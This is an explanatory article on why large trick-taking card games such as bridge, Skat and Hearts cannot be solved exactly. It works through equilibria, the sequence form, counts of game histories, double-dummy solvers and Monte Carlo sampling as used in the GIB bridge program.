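# Why large trick-taking card games cannot be solved exactly, and the approximations used instead

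## Trick-taking games with hidden hands, and what solving one would mean

Trick-taking games are a large family of card games that includes whist, bridge, Skat, Hearts and Spades. Each player holds a hand of cards that the others cannot see. In each round, called a trick, one player leads a card and the others each play one in clockwise order. Whoever played the best card wins the trick and leads the next. Players must follow suit, which means playing a card of the suit led if they have one. A player who has none may play any card. Goadrich, Morenville and Piette (2026) point out in *Valet*, a collection of card games for testing programs, that this shows the whole table that the player is out of that suit. Many games also have a trump suit. The highest trump in a trick wins it, and if nobody plays a trump, the highest card of the suit led wins.

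Bridge and Skat begin with an auction. Players bid for the right to set the terms of play, usually the trump suit, and in exchange promise a certain result. The winner of the auction becomes the declarer, and the defenders try to prevent the declarer from achieving that result.

### Bridge, Skat and Hearts

In bridge, four players form two fixed partnerships and receive thirteen cards each from a 52-card pack. A bid names a number of tricks and a trump suit (or no trumps), so "four spades" is a promise to win ten of the thirteen tricks with spades as trumps. After the opening lead, the declarer's partner, the dummy, lays their hand face up, and the declarer chooses the cards for both hands. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2022), which uses a small bridge endgame as a test problem, therefore counts four hands but only three players. Each of the three sees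 their own cards and the dummy's, and must work out how the remaining cards are split between the other two hands.

Skat has three active players and 32 cards. According to *Skat*, a page on the card-game rules website Pagat, each player gets ten cards and the last two, the skat, lie face down. The winner of the auction, called the declarer, plays alone against the other two and may first pick up the skat and discard any two cards in its place. In most contracts the four jacks are the top trumps, and the declarer must win tricks containing at least 61 of the 120 card points. An ace is worth 11 points, a ten 10, a king 4, a queen 3 and a jack 2. In the Null contract the declarer must instead lose every trick. A declarer who succeeds scores the value of the game, and one who fails generally loses twice that value.

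Hearts has no auction, no trumps and no formal partnerships. Four players hold thirteen cards each and, on most hands, pass three of them to another player before play begins. The aim is to avoid winning penalty cards, which are the hearts, worth one point each, and the queen of spades, worth thirteen. According to Pagat's *Hearts*, a player who wins all the penalty cards has "shot the moon" and may have 26 points added to each opponent's score. The game ends when someone reaches 100, and the lowest score wins.

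### A game small enough to solve by hand

The vocabulary of game theory is easier to learn on something much smaller. Take a single suit of five cards, numbered 1 to 5, with the 5 highest. Bob holds the 4 and the 1, face up like a dummy. Ann gets two of the other three cards at random and keeps them hidden, and the last card goes face down to one side, as in Skat. Ann leads, Bob replies, and then each plays the card that is left. The first trick is worth one point and the second three. (If both tricks counted the same, Bob could win the first one whenever possible and never regret it. The uneven scoring gives him a real decision.)

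| Ann's hand | Ann leads | Bob's points if he plays the 4 | Bob's points if he plays the 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ann takes whatever Bob does not, so their points always add up to four.

The deal is the full initial distribution of the cards, including the one set aside, and here there are three equally likely deals. A history is the deal together with every action so far, such as "Ann holds 5 and 3 and has led the 3". When Bob sees the 3, the history "Ann holds 3 and 2 and has led the 3" is also possible. These two histories form an information set, the set of all histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, so Bob has to make the same choice in both. A world is one complete assignment of the hidden cards that fits what a player has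 seen. Bob starts with three possible worlds, and two remain after Ann leads the 3. Ann sees both hands and can deduce the card set aside, so she always knows the deal.

A pure strategy fixes one action at each information set. Ann has three information sets, one for each hand she might hold, and two possible leads at each, so she has eight pure strategies. Bob also has eight, since he needs a reply to the 5, to the 3 and to the 2. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies.

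Several of these choices are easy. If Ann leads the 5, Bob should throw the 1 under it and keep the 4, which then wins the three-point trick. So Ann should never lead the 5. The hard decisions are which card Ann should lead when she holds the 3 and 2, and whether Bob should take a low lead with the 4 or duck it by playing the 1 and saving the 4.

Suppose Ann always leads the 3 when she holds the 3 and 2. If she leads the 2, she must hold the 5 and 2, and Bob takes the trick for one point. If she leads the 3, she is equally likely to hold the 5 and 3 or the 3 and 2, so ducking wins Bob three points half the time. Ducking therefore averages 1.5 points, while taking the trick always wins 1. Overall, Bob averages 4/3 of a point per deal. Ann does no better by always leading the 2 from that hand, because the same calculation applies with the 2 and the 3 exchanged.

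If Ann tosses a coin to choose her lead when she holds 3 and 2, a lead of the 3 is twice as likely to come from 5 and 3, where she had no sensible alternative, as from 3 and 2. Bridge players call this inference the principle of restricted choice. Ducking then wins Bob three points one time in three, an average of 1, which is the same as he gets by taking the trick. No reply earns him more than 1 point per deal on average. He can secure that 1 point by playing the 4 on every 3 or 2 and the 1 on every 5.

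These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Formally, u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y) for each player and every alternative strategy x′, where u is the player's expected payoff, x is that player's strategy and y is the strategies of everyone else. The maxmin value is the largest expected payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. It is 1 for Bob and 3 for Ann. Ann has to randomise to guarantee 3, because she can guarantee only 2⅔ with a pure strategy. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses, relative to the equilibrium value, against the opponent's best reply. The strategy "always lead the 3 from 3 and 2" has an exploitability of a third of a point.

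The same need appears in one of the first games game theorists studied, the three-card poker that Harold Kuhn devised in 1950. Two players get one card each and may bet or check. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In its equilibria, either player may sometimes bet with the worst card as a bluff, and the first player may sometimes check with the best card as a trap.

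Ann's problem also shows that the value of playing a card in such a game depends on what the opponent believes. When Ann leads the 3 from 3 and 2, she loses one point if Bob believes her other card is the 5, and three if he believes it is the 2. A sensible belief for Bob depends in turn on how Ann would have played a hand she does not hold.

Drawing such conclusions carries a risk for Bob too. If he decides that Ann always leads the 3 from 3 and 2, he will duck every 3 and take every 2. If Ann anticipates this, she leads the 2 from that hand, and Bob's average falls to two thirds of a point. In full-sized games, programs generally benefit from inference, which means estimating the probability of each world from the bids and cards played so far. But Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues (2019) warn in *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* that a clever opponent can likewise deceive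 a player who relies on it.

Defenders in bridge deliberately signal to each other through the cards they play. *GIB* (2011), a paper on a bridge program, gives the example of an unnecessarily high card, which often shows an even number of cards in the suit. The declarer can read such signals too, because tournament rules require a pair to disclose their agreements. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) describes a lead whose meaning is equally clear to the other defender and the declarer. A card that is good for the current trick may therefore be a poor choice because of the information it reveals.

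A player has perfect recall if they never forget what they knew or did. Formally, all histories in one of the player's information sets must contain the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets and actions (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*). Ann and Bob make one real decision each, so they have nothing to forget. If they each held three cards from a longer suit, perfect recall would mean that Ann, when choosing her second card, still remembers the hand she picked up and the card she played from it.

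Perfect recall matters because Kuhn proved that a player who has it can do just as well by randomising separately at each information set as by choosing at random among complete plans. Ann, for example, does not need to randomise over her eight pure strategies. She only needs to toss a coin when she holds the one hand that calls for it. A bridge partnership treated as a single player lacks perfect recall, because that player knows one hand when acting from one seat and a different hand when acting from the other.

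### What counts as a solution

Solving a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, according to *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018), though in real poker it has meant getting as close to one as possible. In the exact solution of the five-card game, when Ann holds the 3 and the 2, she leads the 3 with probability one half.

A weaker standard, the ε-equilibrium, allows a stated error. No player can gain more than ε by deviating, where ε is measured in the game's scoring units. Suppose Ann's coin is slightly biased and she leads the 3 from 3 and 2 with probability 0.55. Bob's best reply is to duck every 3 and take every 2, which earns him one thirtieth of a point more than the equilibrium value. If ε is so small that opponents could not profit from it in a lifetime of play, the difference between an exact and an approximate solution hardly matters in practice.

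People who write bridge software often use "solve" in a different sense, to mean finding the best play of one deal with every card exposed. This is open-card solving, which bridge players call double-dummy solving. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) describes the double-dummy game as one in which everyone sees all the hands. There is no bluffing or guessing, and each position has a definite value that a search of the possible continuations can find. For one suit and two players, there is a complete theory. In *A Solution of Two-Person Single-Suit Whist*, Wästlund treats a suit of 2n cards with n in each hand. Because no card is left over, both players know the whole distribution, and Wästlund gives an efficient algorithm for its value.

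An open-card solution assumes that all hands are visible, while an equilibrium accounts for hidden cards, so the two can give different results. In the five-card game with Ann's cards exposed, Bob makes 1 point when Ann holds 5 and 3, 1 when she holds 5 and 2, and 3 when she holds 3 and 2, an average of 1⅔. Ann can hold him to 1 by playing well when her cards are hidden.

A card player might prefer a more practical definition. Edelkamp (2025), in *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games*, suggests that a game could be considered solved if players could efficiently compute, at every point, the exact probability of winning with each legal card, given everything that has happened. Edelkamp considers this out of reach for games like Skat because there are too many deals and possible sequences of play. These probabilities are also undefined until someone specifies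 how the other players choose their cards. For example, the probability that ducking a 3 succeeds is one half if Ann always leads the 3 from 3 and 2, but one third if she tosses a coin to decide. If the other players are also trying to play well, specifying their choices brings back the problem of finding an equilibrium.

### Two sides, and more than two

The argument for playing an equilibrium strategy is a guarantee that holds in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of such a game has the same value, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2020) observes that if the players alternate seats, the equilibrium player can expect at least a tie. In the five-card game, that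 player averages at least 3 points in Ann's seat and 1 in Bob's, which together make half of the eight points at stake over two deals.

A strategy with this guarantee may not take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. If Bob ducks every 3 and takes every 2, Ann still gives up a full point per deal by tossing a coin, but she could hold him to two thirds of a point by always leading the 2 when she holds the 3 and 2.

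The guarantee does not hold with three or four separate players. Suppose one player in a hand of Hearts is about to shoot the moon, and either of two opponents could prevent it by winning a trick with a single heart in it, which would give that opponent one penalty point. In one equilibrium the left-hand opponent takes the point and the right-hand opponent does not, and in another the roles are reversed. If each opponent follows the equilibrium in which the other takes the point, nobody stops the shooter and both can end up with 26 points. Each has played an equilibrium strategy, but the two strategies belong to different equilibria. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) makes this objection to equilibrium play in multiplayer games in general.

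In the Battle of the Sexes, a textbook game, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) lists its three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to football, or each picks their own favourite with probability 3/5. How well any of these strategies does depends on what the other person has chosen. The game is not zero-sum, but it becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who does nothing and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. A three-player game can therefore have the same problem even when it is zero-sum.

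A cautious player could still use a maxmin strategy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that maxmin and equilibrium play coincide in two-player zero-sum games but differ with more players. In Hearts, maxmin play would mean preparing for three opponents who care only about hurting the player, whereas actual opponents are each trying to keep their own score down.

Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. John Nash proved that every finite game has one, but computing it with three or more players is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems that most researchers expect have no efficient algorithm. Equilibrium strategies can still be useful. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* reports that an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker beat a variety of programs that students had written for a class project. Because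 the game was very small and the result covers only those opponents, it is weak evidence of how an equilibrium strategy would do against strong Hearts players.

Bridge has two opposed sides, so the guarantee is available in principle to a partnership that plans its strategy jointly. In Skat, three rivals compete in the auction, but the card play is a contest between two sides, the declarer and the two defenders, at least while everyone is playing for points and not for a place in the final ranking. Under the basic scoring, only the declarer's total changes, and players settle up by the differences between their totals, so a failed contract earns both defenders the same amount.

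## Exact equilibrium computation, 1944 to 1996, and the size of real card games

Ann had only one difficult decision, so a few lines of arithmetic were enough to find her coin toss. General methods for finding such strategies took decades to develop. They start from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and which became widely known through his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with finitely many pure strategies. If both players may use mixed strategies, the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold them to. In the five-card game both numbers are 1 for Bob, whereas with pure strategies Ann could only hold him to 4/3.

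### From a payoff table to a linear program

Suppose we write a game as a table, with a row for each of Bob's pure strategies, a column for each of Ann's, and Bob's average score in each cell. Ann chooses probabilities for the columns to keep the average score of Bob's best row as low as possible. Her unknowns are these probabilities and a number u, and she minimises u subject to the condition that no row averages more than u. Each condition is a linear inequality, so this is a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve efficiently. Bob has a matching program, in which he chooses probabilities for the rows to maximise the score v that he can guarantee on average against every column.

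*Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (Bernhard von Stengel, 1999) shows that each program is the dual of the other. If a linear program and its dual both have solutions, their optimal values are equal, so u = v, which is the minimax theorem. Von Neumann and George Dantzig noticed this connection in the late 1940s, and Dantzig's simplex algorithm could then find equilibrium strategies from the table.

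Card games are usually described as trees rather than tables, using the extensive form that Harold Kuhn set out in 1953, which groups the histories in the tree into information sets. We can turn such a tree into a table by listing every pure strategy, but the list is usually enormous. A player with ℓ information sets and two choices at each has 2^ℓ pure strategies.

Suppose Ann and Bob each hold three cards from a single suit of nine, the other three cards stay face down, and Ann leads to every trick. Ann can be dealt 84 different hands. A plan for one hand consists of her first lead and her second lead after each of Bob's six possible replies, so each hand has 3 × 2⁶ = 192 plans. A pure strategy needs a plan for every hand, so Ann has 192⁸⁴ pure strategies, or about 6 × 10¹⁹¹. Yet the cards can be dealt and played in only 60,480 ways.

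### The sequence form

Since Ann has perfect recall, she can avoid the list by randomising separately at each information set. But her chance of playing one card and then another is the product of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear. Von Stengel's lecture *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* removes these products by changing the variables.

The new variables are weights on sequences. A sequence lists one player's own moves and the information sets at which the player made them. Suppose Ann holds the 8, 5 and 2 in the nine-card game. She leads the 5 with probability 0.4, and if Bob replies with the 3, she leads the 8 next with probability 0.5. The sequence "5, then 8 after Bob's 3" has weight 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The program treats this weight as a single unknown.

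The weights must satisfy a set of linear equations. The empty sequence has weight 1, and the weights of Ann's three possible first leads from a given hand add up to 1. Leading the 5 has weight 0.4, so if Bob replies with the 3, the weights of Ann's two continuations add up to 0.4. The same is true after any other reply, because Ann's weights leave out the probability of Bob's choice. Ann has 3,277 sequences in this game, including the empty one, in place of her 6 × 10¹⁹¹ pure strategies.

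The probability of a complete history is the probability of the deal times the weight of Ann's sequence times the weight of Bob's. So if we fix one player's weights, the average score is linear in the other player's weights, and the argument from the payoff table works again, with the single number u replaced by one number for each of the opponent's information sets.

In the five-card game, let p and q be the probabilities that Ann leads the 3 and the 2 when she holds both. Let u₃ be the part of Bob's average that comes from deals in which she leads the 3, and u₂ the part from deals in which she leads the 2. Leaving out the lead of the 5, which never helps her, Ann's program is to minimise u₃ + u₂ subject to:

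- u₃ ≥ (1 + p)/3, in case Bob takes the 3
- u₃ ≥ p, in case he ducks it
- u₂ ≥ (1 + q)/3, in case he takes the 2
- u₂ ≥ q, in case he ducks it
- p + q = 1, with neither negative

Adding the first and third lines gives u₃ + u₂ ≥ 1, so Ann cannot hold Bob below 1. She can hold him to exactly 1 only if ducking earns no more than taking, which requires p ≤ ½ and q ≤ ½. The solution is p = q = ½, the coin toss.

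To recover the probability of each move from a solution, we divide the weight of the sequence ending in that move by the weight of the sequence one move shorter. In the earlier example, the probability of leading the 8 is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. This works only if a single sequence leads to each information set, which perfect recall ensures.

Several people found this method independently. Romanovsky (1962), in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, published it in three pages of a Soviet journal, but English-speaking researchers overlooked the paper for decades. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. They used sequence weights for one player but pure strategies for the other, so their program could have exponentially many inequalities. The algorithm does not have to list them all, because it can test any proposed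 strategy by computing the opponent's best reply, in time proportional to the size of the tree (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2024, *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information*). Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, used sequences for both players and obtained a program whose size is linear in the size of the tree.

For two players with perfect recall, this removed the exponential growth that came from listing strategies. But the two defenders in bridge or Skat, treated as one player, have imperfect recall, and Koller and Megiddo also proved that finding what such a player can guarantee is NP-hard. Even without that difficulty, the linear program is useful only if the game tree is small enough to write down.

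### How many histories there are

In a simplified game, two players each hold k cards from a pack of 2k and need not follow suit. There are (2k)!/(k!)² possible deals. Each player can play their cards in k! orders, so each deal allows (k!)² ways to play, for a total of (2k)! complete histories.

We can get the same number by listing the cards in the order they are played. The first card comes from the player who leads first, and the second from the other player. The rules then determine who wins each trick and leads the next, so the list shows who held every card. Each ordering of the pack therefore corresponds to exactly one deal and one way of playing it.

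The same argument applies with more players, so a bridge deal and its play have at most 52! histories for a given contract. In Skat, two cards stay face down and their order does not matter, so the bound is 32!/2!.

| Game | Deals | Ways to play a deal, at most | Complete histories, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two players, 3 cards each | 20 | 36 | 720 |
| Two players, 5 cards each | 252 | 14,400 | 3,628,800 |
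| Two players, 13 cards each | 10,400,600 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Skat, card play only | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁵ |
| Bridge, card play only | 5.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10³⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁶⁷ |

In the two-player rows no card is left over, so each player can deduce the other's hand. Leftover cards would increase the counts. The Skat row is for a declarer who leaves the skat face down. A declarer who picks it up has 66 ways to discard two of twelve cards, which raises the bound to 8.7 × 10³⁶.

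Long, Sturtevant and colleagues report in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* that the largest poker trees researchers could solve grew from 10⁷ states in 2003 to 10¹² by 2010. The later gains came from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a self-play method that needs memory only for the information sets. A deal of five cards each is within the 2003 limit. A deal of seven cards each, with 8.7 × 10¹⁰ histories, is within the 2010 limit, but eight cards each gives 2.1 × 10¹³ histories, which exceeds it.

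The rule that players must follow suit lowers these numbers. Suppose six cards, in two suits of three, are dealt three each to two players, with no trumps. If one player holds a whole suit, neither player can ever follow suit, and all 36 ways of playing the deal are legal. In the other 18 deals, an average of 12 are legal. The total over all 20 deals falls from 720 to 288.

The reduction is much greater in a full pack, but it varies from deal to deal. If the opening leader in a no-trump contract holds all thirteen cards of one suit, that player wins every trick and the others can discard anything, so there are 13!⁴ ways to play. *Transformer Based Planning in the Observation Space* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2024) uses this worst case for Hearts, where the holder of the two of clubs must lead it, leaving 12! × 13!³ ways, or about 1.2 × 10³⁸.

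A simple lower bound counts only the choices of the player who leads each trick. In bridge and Skat, the leader can play any card they hold, so a Skat deal can be played in at least 10! ways and a bridge deal in at least 13!. Across all possible deals, this gives at least 1.0 × 10²² histories for Skat and 3.3 × 10³⁸ for bridge, in a single contract. Long (2011), in *Search, Inference and Opponent Modelling in an Expert-Caliber Skat Player*, makes the same calculation for Skat and multiplies by six game types and three possible declarers, which gives about 1.8 × 10²³. The true totals lie between these lower bounds and the figures in the table, which is a very wide range, but even the lower bound for Skat is ten billion times the size of the largest poker trees solved by 2010.

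Bridge also has an auction with 35 possible bids. Each bid must be higher than the last, and players may also pass, double or redouble. In *How Many Auctions Are There?*, Muller counts seven patterns of passes, doubles and redoubles that can close the auction after the final bid, each ending in three passes. A new bid could replace any of those three passes, so there are 21 ways to get from one bid to the next. Up to three passes can come before the first bid, which makes four ways to begin. For each choice of m bids, the auction can therefore proceed in 4 × 21^(m−1) × 7 ways.

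Adding these up, and including the auction in which everyone passes, gives (4 × 22³⁵ − 1)/3, or about 1.29 × 10⁴⁷. The website Durango Bill gives the same total. Most of these auctions are absurd, but an exact solution must specify a strategy for them too. Combining the auctions with the card play gives an upper bound of about 10¹¹⁵ histories for bridge.

### Deals, worlds and information sets

Three numbers are often quoted for the size of a card game. The first is the number of deals. The second is the number of worlds a player has to consider at one moment, which is the size of a single information set when all play so far has been public. The third is the number of information sets in the whole game, which determines how large a strategy is.

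| | Bridge | Skat | Hearts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deals | 5.4 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Hands a player may pick up | 635,013,559,600 | 64,512,240 | 635,013,559,600 |
| Worlds after seeing only that hand | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ | 42,678,636 | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Worlds for a declarer | 10,400,600 | 184,756 | no declarer |

The first row is the product of the second and third, so mistakes in published counts are easy to catch. Long and colleagues print the number of Skat hands as 364,512,240, with an extra 3 at the front. Rebstock and colleagues put the number of Hearts deals at over 5 × 10²⁶, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred. Edelkamp triples the number of Skat deals with good reason, since any of the three players may lead first.

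The last row assumes that the bridge declarer can see dummy and that the Skat declarer has picked up the skat. Dummy is revealed only after the opening lead, and accounting for that card halves the bridge figure to 5,200,300.

A computer can handle a few million worlds, and their number falls with every card played, while the number of information sets rises. The following figures are for the player on lead in Skat, again assuming that nobody has looked at the skat and that players need not follow suit.

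| Start of trick | Information sets | Worlds in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64,512,240 | 42,678,636 |
| 5 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 84,084 |
| 9 | 1.8 × 10³² | 90 |

Every card played splits information sets, because it rules out the deals in which that card was somewhere else. In poker, as Long and colleagues point out, betting reveals no cards, so a player's information set keeps the same number of states after a bet or a call. Grouping histories into information sets therefore saves much less in Skat than in poker. By the last few tricks, where most of the tree lies, each information set contains only a handful of histories.

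### The memory a strategy would need

The simplest way to store a strategy is a table with an entry for each information set. If players did not have to follow suit, Skat would have about 7 × 10³³ information sets in which the player has a real choice, nearly all of them in the ninth trick.

Counting information sets at the start of the ninth trick, when the leader has two cards and may play either, gives a lower bound consistent with the rules. The leaders' choices in the first eight tricks give at least 10 × 9 × … × 3 = 1,814,400 ways to reach this point from each deal, or 5.0 × 10²¹ histories over all deals. Each information set here contains at most 90 of these histories, so there are at least 5.6 × 10¹⁹ information sets. Storing one eight-byte probability for each would take 440 million one-terabyte drives. This count covers one decision in one contract and assumes that the players who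 follow to a trick never have a choice of card.

The same calculation for bridge uses the start of the twelfth trick. Each player can see their own cards and dummy's, so at most six worlds remain, and there are at least 2.8 × 10³⁷ information sets. At eight bytes each, the table would need 2.2 × 10³⁸ bytes, which would fill one-terabyte memory cards with a total mass about three quarters that of the Moon, at a quarter of a gram per card.

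Symmetry helps only a little. In a no-trump contract the four suits are interchangeable, which reduces the table by a factor of at most 24. With a trump suit, only the other three are interchangeable, so the factor is at most 6. Neighbouring cards in one hand, such as the 7 and 8 in Skat, are often equivalent, but the savings are small compared with a number like 10³⁷.

Solving the game only for the hand a player has picked up makes the tree smaller, but in Skat it still leaves 42,678,636 worlds with at least 10! ways to play each, or at least 1.5 × 10¹⁴ histories. (Long and colleagues call this product a number of information sets, but it counts histories.) The smaller tree also omits the other hands the player might have held. An exact solution has to include them, because the opponents' best replies depend on how the player would have played them, as Bob's reply to Ann's 3 did.

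## Solving with all cards face up and averaging over sampled deals, 1989 to 2001

When all the cards are face up, a program has only one deal to consider, and the value of each position depends only on the play that can follow it. Bridge programs began using this in the late 1990s. They dealt out the hidden cards at random many times, solved each deal face up, and played the card that did best on average.

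### Solving one deal

Minimax finds the value of a position by working backwards from the end of the deal. When no cards are left, the program counts the declarer's tricks. At each earlier position, the declarer's side picks the card that leads to the highest count, and the defenders pick the card that leads to the lowest. In the test deals described in *GIB*, players had about four choices per turn. At that rate, a full deal has 4⁵² (about 2 × 10³¹) lines of play.

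Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot change the answer. If the program has found a lead that brings the declarer nine tricks, and then finds a defence that holds the declarer to eight on another lead, it can drop the second lead without looking at the defenders' other replies. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the cards. If it always tries the best card first, it examines only about the square root of the original number of lines, but for a full deal that is still 4.5 × 10¹⁵ lines.

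*Search Algorithms for a Bridge Double Dummy Solver* (Haglund, 2008) describes further ways to shorten the search, used in a solver called DDS. According to its home page, *Double Dummy Solver*, DDS first appeared in 2006 and is the most widely used public-domain solver for bridge. DDS tests whether one side can win a target number of tricks, then raises or lowers the target until it finds the exact number. If a player holds the ace and king of a suit, DDS tries just one of them, because the result is the same. It also counts the tricks the side on lead can take immediately, and stops searching if those are enough to reach the target.

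Different orders of play often lead to the same position, so programs keep a transposition table, a store of positions they have already solved. Ginsberg (1996), in *Partition Search*, made these tables far more useful by storing sets of positions with the same value. Haglund gives an example with two tricks left. North leads the ace of hearts, and the other players follow with the queen, 9 and 7. North then leads the ace of spades, and everyone else discards a diamond. The heart won because it was the highest, but any spade would have won the second trick, even the 2, because nobody else had a spade. So the program can store a single result that covers every position with the same suit lengths in which North leads and has the highest heart.

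The search must keep these sets accurate as it works back towards the start of the deal. It can record a set as a win if a single winning move is available in every position in the set, but as a loss only if every move from every position loses.

Ginsberg tested the method on 1,000 random deals of 12 to 48 cards, because the older solver generally could not solve deals with all 52. Where the older solver visited x positions, the new method visited about 1.57 × x^0.76, or about 57,000 positions instead of a million. It solved full deals in about a second, visiting 18,000 positions on average. The alpha-beta program that Allen (1990) distributed needed about 20 minutes for a full test deal on a workstation of its time, and it checked only whether the contract could succeed.

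Solving a typical bridge deal now takes a small fraction of a second. Skat is easier still, and a solver from 2006 needed about ten milliseconds for a typical hand. Some deals are much harder. In one, each player is missing a suit and nobody holds two neighbouring cards, so players can often discard any card and few of their choices are equivalent. DDS took more than 90 minutes to solve it on a mid-2000s home computer.

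### Solving every ending in advance

Retrograde analysis solves all endings instead of one deal at a time. It starts with every position in which each player has one card, uses those results to solve every position with two cards each, and continues backwards. Chess and checkers programs have long used databases built this way. Bridge looked unsuitable because there are about 10³⁰ positions with seven cards in each hand, counting positions with different trump suits separately. Ranking the cards of each suit only relative to one another and removing other symmetries still leaves 2 × 10¹⁷.

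Stone, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2024), in *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis*, applied Ginsberg's idea to this problem and solved all endings with 24 cards. Their 2025 paper of the same name extended the result to 28 cards. The program picks an unsolved position and finds its value by searching one trick ahead and looking up the resulting positions in the database of endings with fewer cards. It then replaces as many low cards as it can with an x, meaning "any low card", and checks that every position in the resulting set has the same value. It stores the set and moves on to a position that no stored set covers.

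Suppose eight spades are left, two in each hand, and North has the 9 and 8. North and South win both tricks wherever the other six cards are, so one entry covers 90 positions. The program cannot also replace the 8 with an x, because the entry would then cover deals in which West holds the 8 and 7 and wins a trick.

The 28-card database contains 7 × 10¹¹ sets and takes up 1.4 tebibytes (about 1.5 trillion bytes). Building it took roughly 140 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Looking up the last seven tricks saves a solver about 90% of its search. Stone, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, in *Scaling and Validating Set-Based Retrograde Analysis*, have since completed the 32-card database, which needs 28 tebibytes, and begun work on 36 cards. They had expected database size to peak at 40 or 44 cards, but now expect it to peak at 48 or 52. They think covering full deals may take one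 or two decades without better algorithms.

Their main goal is to study bidding, where a program needs the values of huge numbers of deals. Even a complete database would contain only face-up values, so it would not show how a declarer should play when the defenders' cards are hidden.

### Averaging over possible deals

The usual way to apply a face-up solver to hidden cards is Perfect Information Monte Carlo, or PIMC. David Levy proposed it for bridge in 1989, in *The Million Pound Bridge Program*. To choose a card, the program does the following:

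1. Sample a set of worlds that fit the bidding and the play so far.
2. For each legal card and each world, play the card and solve the rest of the deal face up.
3. Average each card's results over the worlds, and play the card with the highest average.

Suppose three tricks remain in a no-trump contract and South is the declarer. Dummy, sitting North, has ♠K, ♠J and ♥A. South holds ♠4, ♠3 and ♥2 and leads the ♠4, and West plays the ♠6. The program must choose between dummy's king and jack. The five unseen cards are ♠A, ♠Q, ♥9, ♥8 and ♥7, of which West has two and East three. West opened the bidding, so the sample contains more deals in which West has the ace.

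| West's other cards | East's cards | Declarer's tricks after the king | Declarer's tricks after the jack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ♠A ♥9 | ♠Q ♥8 ♥7 | 2 | 1 |
| ♠A ♥8 | ♠Q ♥9 ♥7 | 2 | 1 |
| ♠A ♥7 | ♠Q ♥9 ♥8 | 2 | 1 |
| ♠Q ♥9 | ♠A ♥8 ♥7 | 1 | 2 |
| ♥9 ♥8 | ♠A ♠Q ♥7 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.6 | 1.2 |

In the first world, dummy's king beats East's queen, dummy's heart wins the next trick, and West's ace takes the last. If dummy plays the jack instead, East wins with the queen and West's ace later beats the king. In the fourth world, East's ace wins the first trick whichever card dummy plays, so losing the jack and keeping the king is better. PIMC plays the king because that play has the higher average.

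The solver has to find how many tricks each playable card leads to in every sampled deal, not just which card is best. This is because when there are three or more choices, a card that is second best in every deal can have the highest average.

### How GIB used the method

Before GIB, bridge programs mostly tried to imitate human experts. They classified each deal by the technique it seemed to require, such as a finesse (trying to win a trick with a card lower than one the opponents hold) or a squeeze (forcing an opponent to throw away a useful card). One program, Python, could recognise a squeeze but could not prepare one. Bridge Baron added a planning system, but this improved its results only slightly. The strongest programs were still a little weaker than average club players, and in 1994 the world champion Bob Hamman said that bridge programs were worse than hopeless.

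Ginsberg introduced GIB in 1998. It was the first competitive program to use Levy's idea, and it usually sampled 50 worlds for each decision. GIB dealt hands that matched the suit lengths suggested by the auction, then kept those on which its own bidding rules would have produced the bids it had seen. Doing the same for every card played would have taken too long, so it gave each world a weight instead. Suppose that, in 80% of the worlds where West holds a certain king, failing to play it would be a mistake. If West does not play it, GIB counts this as odds of 4 to 1 that West does not have it. (The odds should strictly be 5 to 1, because a player who never errs would hold the king back in 20% of the worlds where they have it, and always fails to play it where they do not.)

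These weights can change the choice of card. In the worked example, the king and the jack would tie if each of the three worlds where West has the ace had a third of the weight of each of the others.

GIB also used sampling to bid. For each possible bid, it generated deals that fitted the auction and used a database of about 3,000 rules to predict how the bidding would continue. It then solved the play in the final contract with all cards face up and chose the bid with the best average score. Errors in the database could lead to bad bids. If the rules contained a foolish response to a rare bid such as seven diamonds, GIB would make that bid often, because the database predicted that its opponents would blunder.

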